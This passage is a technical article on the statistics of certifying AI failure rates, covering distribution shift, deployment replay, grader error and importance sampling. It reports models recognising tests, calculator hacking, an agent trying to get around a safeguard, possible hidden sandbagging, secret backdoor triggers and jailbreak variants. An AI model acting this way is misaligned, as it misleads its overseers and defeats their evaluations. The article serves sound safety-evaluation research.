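Salako and Zhao prove that if an assessor allows any chance of positive correlation between tests, more clean tests eventually reduce the assessor's confidence that the system is within the failure limit, and that confidence tends to zero. As testing continues, a system with a small, nonzero failure rate and independent failures becomes less likely to produce a clean record, while a system over the limit whose tests are perfectly correlated still almost always produces one. After a million clean tests, the record is therefore more likely under the correlation to which the assessor gave a 5% chance than under most of the systems within the limit. Allowing for negative correlation has almost no effect.

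The word "unnecessity" in the title means that an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation, not that correlation is harmless. The result also depends on the assessor using a continuous distribution, which gives zero probability to a system that never fails. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results showing that if the assessor gives that possibility some weight, the conclusions with and without the independence assumption agree much better, even after very many failure-free tests. Their model covers only dependence between one test and the next, so it cannot represent failures that recur at intervals or a system that changes after an update.

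They suggest that clean results might cluster in an unreliable system because the tests are too easy or because the check on the results misses failures. Kaur adds a reason specific to AI. A model that recognises a test may adopt a single policy throughout, and the tester then learns only what that policy reveals, however many prompts they run.

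## When test inputs differ from real use

A test with no failures bounds the failure rate only for the distribution its inputs were sampled from. Suppose a tester samples a million English chat messages, sees no failures and reports an upper bound of 3 in a million. If the developer then launches the system in Finland, that bound doesn't apply to messages in Finnish, and the system could fail on all of them.

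Kaur's general construction uses a system that fails on every input in some region A and nowhere else. Let Q be the distribution of test inputs and P the distribution in use. A can be so rare under Q that the test will almost certainly finish without a failure, yet make up nearly all of P, so that the system fails nearly all the time in use. A test with no failures on Q therefore gives no upper bound on the failure rate under P unless the tester also assumes something about how the two distributions are related.

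### Inputs that the test never sampled

The simplest assumption is that most real use follows the test distribution and a share ε is of some kind that the test never sampled. The failure rate in use is then

p = (1 − ε) × (rate on the tested kind) + ε × (rate on the untested kind).

If a fraction ε of real inputs is of a kind the test did not include, the test bounds the failure rate only on the rest. That bound, b, is about 3/n after n trials without a failure. The failure rate on the untested kind could be as high as 1, so the overall failure rate p can be as high as (1 − ε)b + ε, or just under b + ε.

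Certifying a failure rate of one in a million therefore requires ε below one in a million, however many inputs are tested. At 100 million queries a day, this means that fewer than 100 of each day's queries can fall outside what the test represents. The table shows how many failures a day the bound allows at that volume.

| Clean trials | Nothing untested | ε = 1 in a million | ε = 1 in 10,000 | ε = 1 in 100 |
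|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100,000 | 100,100 | 110,000 | 1.1 million |
| 3 million | 100 | 200 | 10,100 | 1 million |
| 3 billion | 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |

If 1% of use is untested, going from 3 million trials to 3 billion buys almost nothing.

The tester can learn ε, the share of real queries of a kind the test leaves out, only by looking at real use. Showing with 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million takes 3 million real queries, none of that kind. The failure test itself needs as many, so a tester who has 3 million real queries would do better to run the system on them.

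If a tester can argue that the system fails on at most a share f of the untested inputs, they can replace ε in the bound with εf. For example, if 1% of use is new and the system fails on at most one in 1,000 new inputs, the bound rises by one in 100,000. But the tester needs evidence for f from outside the test, such as results on similar inputs.

### Inputs that are more common in use than in the test

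Often the test includes every kind of input, but in the wrong proportions. Suppose no input is more than w times as common in use as in the test, so that P(x) ≤ w × Q(x) for every input x. If h(x) is the probability that the system fails on x, the failure rate in use is

Σ P(x)h(x) ≤ w × Σ Q(x)h(x),

which is w times the failure rate on the test distribution. The upper bound after n clean trials is therefore 3w/n, and certifying a target rate p0 takes 3w/p0 clean trials. The true rate reaches this bound if the system fails only on inputs that the test undersampled by the full factor of w.

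*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. If 1% of the test trips and 95% of the owner's trips are in snow, w is 95. Three million clean trips then certify a failure rate of about one in 10,500 trips for this owner, rather than one in a million. For a whole fleet that makes 2% of its trips in snow, w is 2, so the same test can certify a much lower failure rate for the fleet than for some of its customers.

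The two bounds combine. If a share ε of use consists of inputs more than w times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most wb + ε. A tester who knows the ratio for each input, not just the maximum, can get a better bound by weighting each test result by its ratio.

Srivastava also proves a lower bound on the worst-case error of any statistical method when failures depend on a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use. Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in 10% of real inputs, and the system always fails when it appears. With 1,000 random test inputs, any estimate of the deployed failure rate has an average error of at least 2.3 percentage points in the worst case. By the rule of three, the tester needs 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

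These worst cases show that a clean test cannot rule out such a system, but not that any real system is like this. The most extreme case is a trigger that works like a password and is hidden more carefully than ordinary failures are. Srivastava shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, whoever deploys a model could hold a secret that switches on unsafe behaviour, while no tester with realistic computing power could tell the model from a safe one.

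### How far benchmarks are from ordinary use

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. She scored similarity in two ways, by the words the prompts share and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. Average similarity was 0.18 or 0.19 among prompts within the benchmarks, but about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real queries.

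The two benchmarks also overlap. Kaur concludes that both sample a narrow range of possible attacks, so finding no failures on either is weaker evidence than the total number of prompts suggests.

Neither result gives a value for ε or w, because a similarity score does not measure how much more often a given kind of input occurs in use than in the test. It does show that treating a benchmark as a sample of ordinary traffic is a poor assumption. Kaur limits her claim to ordinary traffic. A set of attack prompts could be far from what most people type but close to what real attackers type, as its designers intended.

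### Replaying real conversations

The direct way to shrink ε and w is to test on real use. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation approximates this by replaying traffic from the previous model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations and delete everything after each chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model with fixed instructions counts the known kinds. The share of replies that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the same grading model scores its real replies to check the forecast.

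The study's 1.3 million conversations came from four GPT-5 series releases, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, eleven of which were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine covered behaviour such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished work.

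Even this sample excludes ChatGPT Enterprise customers, API traffic, temporary chats, users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues say their results best represent the traffic that remains. For a certificate covering all of ChatGPT, the excluded traffic would count towards ε. For example, if 5% of messages came in conversations with attached files, the replay alone could not bring the bound below 5%.

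### How good the forecasts were

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the replay software after the model's release, and registered a revised set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day. For the earlier models, the team made its forecasts in hindsight.

Across three releases and 20 categories, forecast and actual rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate. The researchers also tested whether the method could predict if a harm would become more or less common, and compared it with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Thirteen rates of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one release to the next. The replay method correctly predicted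 the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted seven.

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content. Every model scored zero failures on those prompts, so the tests could not show a change. In real use, extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The replay method correctly forecast a rise, but only to 1.3 per 100,000, which is two or three replies in a sample of 200,000. Counts that small can easily show a change in the wrong direction.

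One forecast that requires no testing is that every rate will stay where it was for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in three of the nine whose rates changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably emphasize the first group, since large changes matter most, but a developer doesn't know before release which group a category will fall into.

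The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off calculations as web searches. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. At 100 million replies a day, the forecast rate would produce 1,700 cases daily and the actual rate 35,200. The previous model's rate, 11 per 100,000, would have been a better forecast.

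A small sample cannot explain this miss. In 200,000 replies, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means three or four cases. Even with four, the 95% upper bound is under 5 per 100,000, and the real rate was more than seven times that bound. Ten times as many replays would have narrowed the interval without correcting the estimate.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations and compared the replays with what the model had originally done. Most of the largest errors remained, so the mix of conversations was not the main problem. The researchers suspect that the replay software generated replies differently from the software that serves users, and say they have since fixed this. Without such differences, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

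Neither ε nor w covers this kind of error, because both bounds assume that the system treats an input the same way in testing and in use. A tester could add a safety factor based on past misses. To allow for another miss as bad as this one, a zero-failure test would need about 63/p0 trials instead of 3/p0, and it still would not cover a worse miss.

The mix of conversations also changes while a model is in use. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, though OpenAI was also changing the model's instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues conclude that replaying only the most recent conversations might have worked better than sampling from a long period.

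### Replaying agents

An agent is harder to replay, because its actions depend on files, websites and other programs that may have changed since the original task. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

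In one test of realism, another model saw one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. With no extra information, it mistook the simulation for the real continuation 11.6% of the time. With all the extra information, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. This shows that the judge could not tell the two apart, but not that the agent fails equally often in both.

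OpenAI has since used the method on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra never tried to get around a safeguard called Auto-Review, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of cases, according to the analyst firm Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. If Astra's result covers all 54,000 tasks and the tasks were independent, the upper bound on its rate of such attempts is about one in 18,000. This bound applies to tasks like those of OpenAI's own staff, and outside customers may give the agent quite different work.

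### The smallest rate a replay can detect

Before checking GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in them at a rate of about 0.003% or more. For their sample of 700,000 conversations, the rule of three gives a lower threshold of 0.0004%, or one in 233,000. The 0.003% figure looks like the rule's result for 100,000 trials.

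The threshold is higher because the researchers assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds of behaviour and split the 5% risk of error among them, leaving 0.5% for each. The rule of three uses three expected cases because the chance of seeing none is then 5%. The researchers needed the number of expected cases at which the chance of seeing fewer than ten is 0.5%.

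| Cases the audit must see | Expected cases needed, 5% risk | Expected cases needed, 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| At least 10 | 15.7 | 20.0 |

The audit's threshold was 20 in 700,000 conversations, or one in 35,000 (0.00286%). It found no new behaviour, but at 100 million replies a day, each undiscovered behaviour could still occur about 2,860 times a day. Calculator hacking remains the only evidence that the audit can detect what it should. The 700,000 conversations also took place after the release. A replay of 200,000 conversations before the release would have had a threshold of one in 10,000.

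OpenAI states a lower limit of one in 200,000 messages for the behaviours that the method can measure, without deriving it. How well the figure holds up depends on which sample it refers to:

| Replies examined | Expected cases at 1 in 200,000 | Chance of seeing at least one | 95% upper bound if none appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 | 63% | 1 in 67,000 |
| 700,000 | 3.5 | 97% | 1 in 233,000 |
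| 1.3 million | 6.5 | 99.8% | 1 in 430,000 |

The stated limit is close to what the rule of three gives for 700,000 replies. The 200,000 conversations available from each earlier release would miss a behaviour at that rate more than a third of the time. Estimating the rate takes more observed cases than detecting the behaviour. A margin of error of roughly 50% requires about four cases, so a sample of 200,000 can measure rates down to about one in 50,000 with that precision.

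### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors do not have OpenAI's traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 of these conversations, had each of five OpenAI models write a new final reply, and compared the failure rates in 19 categories with those in real use.

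The 0.003% figure in this study is the rule-of-three bound. A behaviour that occurs in three of every 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the sample.

About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covered three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic. A factor of 11 is tolerable when the aim is to find out which failures are common, but an auditor who allowed for an error that large in a certificate would need 11 times as many clean trials, or 33/p0. At that standard, 100,000 clean replies would support a limit of only about one in 3,000.

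WildChat's errors were largest in six categories closely tied to agents, including lying about tools, claiming that unfinished work was complete and promising to work in the background. They were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Few people used chatbots as agents in 2023, so WildChat contains little agentic use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. More conversations from the same source would not fill this gap.

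Model rankings held up better than failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked an OpenAI model to judge the replies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a general tendency that carries over to high-stakes situations, or that Petri's scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures. WildChat would be useful evidence about rare, serious harms only if the first explanation is right, and the study cannot show which one is.

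### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test, so its test results may not match its behaviour in real use. To measure how easily a model can recognise a test, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 generate replies in real use, in simulated deployment and in traditional tests, then asked separate copies of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also used other monitors to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment and, more broadly, for any reasoning about how people were overseeing it.

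| Source of the conversations | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning about oversight | Reasoning that it is being tested for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% | 0.007% |
| Traditional alignment tests | 99.99–100% | 62–76% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Traditional capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0.8–29% | none found |

The cues that an input was a test were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the model misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

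Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of test inputs but mistakes 5% of real ones for tests. Inputs that it does not take for tests make up 1% of the test and 95% of real use, so w is 95. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the w bound is 9.5%, compared with 0.1% if test inputs matched real use. Only about 30 of those trials tested how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real. If the model recognises every test input, as happened in several of the traditional tests, there are no such trials and the test gives no bound.

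A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In the traditional alignment tests, though, the monitors judged that GPT-5.2's reasoning about being tested or overseen affected its decisions more often than in simulated deployment. Even a small effect could invalidate a certified failure rate of one in a million. The tester would have to show that the model fails at nearly the same rate whether or not it recognises the test.

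Simulated deployment largely avoids the problem, since GPT-5.2 labelled simulated and real conversations as tests about equally often. That result comes from one model and conversations that ordinary users started. Tests for the worst harms need situations that hardly ever occur in ordinary traffic, so testers have to invent them, and GPT-5.2 recognised invented tests almost every time.

Later models may make the problem worse. The AI news publication Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found more awareness of testing in GPT-6 Astra and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment. Transformer also reports that OpenAI wrote in its report on Astra that if the model secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

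### Users who look for failures

Some people search for failures on purpose, so their inputs do not resemble a random sample of ordinary use. Suppose a certain phrase gets past a model's safeguards but appears by chance only once in a trillion ordinary queries. At 100 million queries a day, that is about once in 27 years, and no feasible random test would find it. If someone then posts the phrase online and 10,000 people a day try it, the failure rate rises from one in a trillion to one in 10,000, although the model has not changed.

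With w at 100 million, even 3 billion clean trials give an upper bound of 10%. The ε bound is more useful here because it adds only the attackers' share of traffic, one in 10,000 in this example. That may be acceptable for harms that add up, such as rude replies. But if a harm must not happen even once, every attacker must fail, and attackers can keep trying. If each automated variation on a request has a one in 100,000 chance of success, independently of the others, a script that sends 300,000 variations has a 95% chance of at least one success.

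Testing on known attacks helps less than one would expect from the number of prompts. A model may learn to refuse a particular wording and still answer the same request in the past tense, in another language, in code or as part of a role-play. A clean run on a fixed set of prompts doesn't measure how consistently a model refuses such variations, or how much more often new kinds of attack succeed than known ones. Kaur recommends that developers report both.

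Replayed traffic contains real attacks, but people developed them against the previous model. A new model may resist all of them and still have weaknesses of its own, which attackers start to look for only once they can use it. This is one reason to release a model in stages, so that the first attacks come while few people are using it.

As far as Kaur knows, no large public collection of real attack traffic exists, so nobody outside the AI companies can check how closely the existing attack benchmarks match real attacks. She considers building such a collection a higher priority than enlarging the benchmarks. It would need constant updating, since attackers abandon methods that stop working.

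## When the grader makes mistakes

A test of 3 million replies with no recorded failures is good evidence of a low failure rate only if the grader would have detected a failure. The grader in a test this size is usually another language model, which will pass some failures and flag some acceptable replies.

Sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that the grader flags. Specificity, c, is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, real failures add sp to the share of flagged outputs, and acceptable outputs add (1 − c)(1 − p). The flagged rate is therefore

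f = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p).

### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 trials, and the grader catches every failure and passes 99.9% of acceptable outputs. In 3 million trials, the grader flags about 30 real failures and 3,000 acceptable outputs. A tester who reported the share of flagged outputs as the failure rate would overstate the true rate about a hundredfold.

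A grader can look accurate on a test set with many failures and still produce mostly false alarms in real use. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a safety method for models that process audio, compared a model grader with human annotators on 500 outputs. The grader flagged 43 of the 314 safe outputs and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. About 81% of its flags were correct, but only because more than a third of the outputs were unsafe. If one output in 100,000 were unsafe, the same error rates would produce nearly 14,000 false alarms for each real failure.

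*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Over six months, the company's graders flagged 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model disagreed with 94% of those flags. On a set of 2,482 invented cases, 24 of 4,002 flags were correct. The team then chose a grading model for each type of failure, required several runs of the same grader to agree before raising a flag, and told the graders to ignore borderline cases. Afterwards, 43 of 88 flags were correct. Part of the improvement came from counting fewer things as failures, which suits a company looking for faults worth fixing but changes the failure rate that a certificate would bound.

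The usual remedy, as in the earlier cost estimate, is to use the grader as a filter and have people review only what it flags. When failures are rare, the number of reviews is about n(1 − c). For 3 million trials, the 3,000 reviews needed at 99.9% specificity rise to 30,000 at 99% and 150,000 at 95%.

A second model can reduce the number of flagged outputs that people have to read, but each stage can miss real failures. If the filter catches 95% of failures and the second model keeps 95% of those, people never see about 10% of the failures. The second model also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 outputs that one grader had flagged as harmful and agreed in only 1,437 cases. Four other graders did only slightly better than chance on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. When all but one of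 these graders misjudged an output, the remaining one usually did too. The outputs were harder than average because the first grader had already flagged them, but a second grader would have to sort the same kind of outputs.

### Missed failures weaken the bound

Reviewers can dismiss false alarms, but they never see the failures that the filter passed. A trial produces a failure that the grader catches with probability sp, so n trials produce none with probability (1 − sp)^n. The zero-failure calculation then bounds sp, not p, at about 3/n, which gives

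p ≤ 3/(ns).

A grader that catches half the failures doubles the number of trials needed. Here s is the share of real failures caught by the whole grading process, so a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a real failure also lowers s.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated graders on the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models to harmful requests with an attack attached. One of the researchers read every reply and labelled 48 as harmful. The table shows the errors of four graders against those labels, and the effect the same error rates would have in a large test.

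| Grader | Harmful replies missed, of 48 | Acceptable replies flagged, of 992 | Reviews in 3 million trials | Trials without a confirmed failure to certify 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 82,000 | 3.5 million |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 60,000 | 3.2 million |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 18,000 | 5.3 million |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 136,000 | 11 million |

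These results cover two older models, one kind of attack and one person's labels, and the rates would probably differ on ordinary traffic. The HarmBench classifier needs the fewest reviews but misses 44% of the harmful replies, so Llama Guard 3 would be the better filter for a certificate despite its false alarms.

A grader can also miss almost every failure of one type, which a single value of s doesn't show. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for misinformation. If a system's rare failures were all of this kind, s would be close to zero, and even billions of clean trials would prove very little.

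### Measuring sensitivity takes known failures

Testers can measure sensitivity only on outputs they already know to be failures. The zero-failure arithmetic also applies here, with misses in place of failures. It takes 59 known failures with no misses to show that sensitivity is above 95%, and 299 to show that it is above 99%.

If a system fails once in 100,000 replies, people would have to read about 5.9 million random replies to find 59 failures. A tester who could do that would not need an automated grader. Checking a sample of the replies that the grader passed is not enough either. If people read 3,000 of them and find no failures, they have shown only that fewer than about one in 1,000 is a missed failure, which is too loose a bound to show that the system meets a limit of one in a million.

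Testers therefore have to invent failures or provoke them. Rohlfs and colleagues invented 570 failures, with 12 to 79 for each grader, and their final graders caught every one. The lower limit of the 95% interval for sensitivity was only 73.5% for the grader with 12 cases, and 95.4% for the one with 79. The team designed the cases to be unambiguous and dropped the borderline ones, so the graders may miss a larger share of failures in real use.

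*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of examples matters. When only the style of the outputs changed, the share of harmful outputs that a grader missed rose by up to 24 percentage points on the same data. Deliberate attacks made some graders pass every harmful output. The reference model that Kaur recommends for measuring how often an attack works may be a more realistic source of failures to test a grader on, since a model known to have a dangerous capability can produce examples of it.

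### Combining the two bounds

Suppose 3 million independent trials produce no confirmed failures, and the grader has caught all 79 known failures in a separate check. The certificate depends on both results, so the tester can split the 5% risk of error between them, 2.5% each.

At 97.5% confidence, the trials show that sp is below 3.69/n, or 1.23 in a million. The 79 known failures show that s is above 95.4%, because the lower limit of a two-sided 95% interval is also a one-sided 97.5% bound. Dividing gives

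p ≤ 1.23 / 0.954 = 1.29 in a million.

| Known failures the grader caught | Lower bound on sensitivity | Upper bound on p after 3 million clean trials | Failures a day at 100 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 73.5% | 1.67 in a million | 167 |
| 45 of 48 (Llama Guard 3) | 82.8% | 1.49 in a million | 149 |
| 79 of 79 | 95.4% | 1.29 in a million | 129 |
| Perfect grader | 100% | 1.00 in a million | 100 |

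With only 12 known failures, the bound is still within a factor of two of the ideal. This works because an upper bound on p needs only a rough value of s, provided that the known failures resemble the real ones.

### Correcting a measured rate

When failures are common enough to count, testers can estimate the true rate from the flagged rate without reviewing every flag. Solving the flagged-rate equation for p gives

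p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of another model's replies, its error rates from the table above would give a corrected failure rate of about 3.3%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in s and c as well as in f. In its simulations, intervals based on the raw flagged rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. In one example with 70% specificity and 90% sensitivity, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points required about 200 human-labelled outputs.

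They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven model graders tested would have given a more precise estimate on Chatbot Arena than using the same human labels directly. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a model grader did have the advantage in precision.

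The correction breaks down when false alarms outnumber failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it with a grader whose measured specificity was 91 out of 94. Such a grader flags about 3.2% of items even if none are failures, so the corrected rate is negative whenever the grader flags less than 3.2%. The study replaced these negative rates with zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one catalogue from only three labelled examples, and three of its four corrected rates there were negative.

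If one output in 100,000 is a failure and the grader has 99.9% specificity, false alarms are 100 times as common as failures. A 1% error in the estimated false-alarm rate is then as large as the failure rate. To estimate the failure rate to within about 50%, the tester would have to know the false-alarm rate to within about 0.5%. That takes about 40,000 false alarms, and so 40 million human-labelled outputs. Having humans label outputs for failures directly would give the same precision with about 400,000 outputs.

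*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the estimate. For a target rate p0, the tester checks whether the flagged rate is below

(1 − c) + (s + c − 1) × p0.

With Llama Guard 3's error rates, a 5% limit on failures becomes a 6.6% limit on flags, which is practical to test. A one-in-a-million limit on failures becomes a limit on flags less than 0.0001 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. No realistic set of labels could measure the false-alarm rate that precisely, so for rare failures the tester has to review the flags and use 3/(ns).

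### Error rates change with the model

Reusing a grader's error rates on a new model saves labels, but the corrected results can be worse than the uncorrected ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan-Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, widened that gap to 33 points.

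The correction divides by s + c − 1, so when that value is small, small errors in s or c cause large errors in the corrected result. The value was about 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels for each model and refines the estimate with the grader's verdicts, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points. Fiedler advises reporting s, c and their uncertainty for each model, and making weaker claims when s + c − 1 is low.

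Changing the grader can shift measured results as much as changing the model. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to the grading model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not become less accurate. A certificate therefore needs error rates for the exact grader version used.

### What counts as a failure

Some disagreements between graders are not mistakes at all, because the graders apply different definitions. The failure rates that Broadwater found for Gemma and GPT-OSS with repeated sampling used the broadest of three definitions, and the same replies give very different rates under the other two:

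| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3n E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful content, no clear refusal or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Changing only the definition of failure multiplies Gemma's failure rate by 3.6 and GPT-OSS's by 6. Gemma often gave a harmless answer to a harmful request instead of refusing, which counted as a failure under the grader's instructions. GPT-OSS rarely did this, but 6.1% of its replies were gibberish. A buyer who accepts failure rates up to 10% would accept GPT-OSS under all three definitions and Gemma only under the narrowest.

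When a grader uses a scale, the cutoff is part of the definition of failure. Wan and colleagues had a model rate replies from 1 to 5 for harm. Counting every score of 3 or more as a failure gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. In one case, a Llama model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. Of 76 papers they reviewed on attacking language models, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

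Human labels depend on a definition too. The annotator in that study counted instructions for making a weapon as harmful even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model had complied with the request, not whether its answer was accurate. A grader's sensitivity and specificity hold only for the definition used to make the labels, so a tester cannot use them for a certificate that defines failure differently.

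## Sampling where failures are likely

Even with a perfect grader, a random test of a reliable system uses nearly all its trials on inputs the system handles correctly. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, an estimate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 10 million trials. Importance sampling can need far fewer. The tester runs the inputs most likely to cause failures more often than they occur in use, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling.

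### Weighting each failure

As before, P is the distribution of inputs in use and Q the distribution of test inputs, but the tester now chooses Q. The tester draws n inputs from Q, runs the system on each and scores the results. Each failure then counts not as 1 but as P(x)/Q(x), the input's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test. If the test draws an input 50 times as often as users send it, a failure on that input counts as one-fiftieth. The estimate is the average,

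p̂ = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. On average it equals the true rate, provided that Q can draw every input on which the system can fail.

Suppose an AI medical assistant makes dangerous errors only on questions about drug doses for newborns. These make up 0.1% of its queries, and it gets 1% of them wrong, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A tester who knows this can sample only those questions. Each is then 1,000 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure counts as 0.001 of a failure. In 10,000 trials the tester sees about 100 failures, and the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.001/10,000, or one in 100,000. This estimate is about as precise as one from 10 million random trials.

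The saving depends on the variance of the estimate,

(1/n) × [Σ P(x)² h(x)/Q(x) − p²],

where h(x) is again the probability that the system fails on x. An input adds most to this sum if the system often fails on it and Q rarely draws it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the same variance, as a multiple of p², in a more revealing form:

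(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of trials from Q that fail, and D measures how far Q distorts the mix of failures. A good Q therefore produces failures often and in the same mix as real use. In the newborn example, r is 1% and D is zero, so the relative variance is 99/n and the relative standard error at 10,000 trials is about 10%.

The ideal Q would draw only failures, in their real proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single trial would give p exactly. But the tester would need to know p already to build this Q. When the same input fails only some of the time, choosing inputs cannot remove all the variance, and the best Q draws each input in proportion to P(x)√h(x).

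### Arithmetic problems with adjustable parameters

The tester in the example knew where the failures were, whereas Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tried to learn this from test results. They used nine templates for school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a benchmark on which leading models now score almost perfectly. In one template, a fish has several smaller fish attached to it, and the model must calculate their combined length as a percentage of the big fish's. Changing the names and numbers gives about 100,000 versions of each template, all equally likely under P.

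The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a low reasoning setting. Each model answered each version several times, and the version counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

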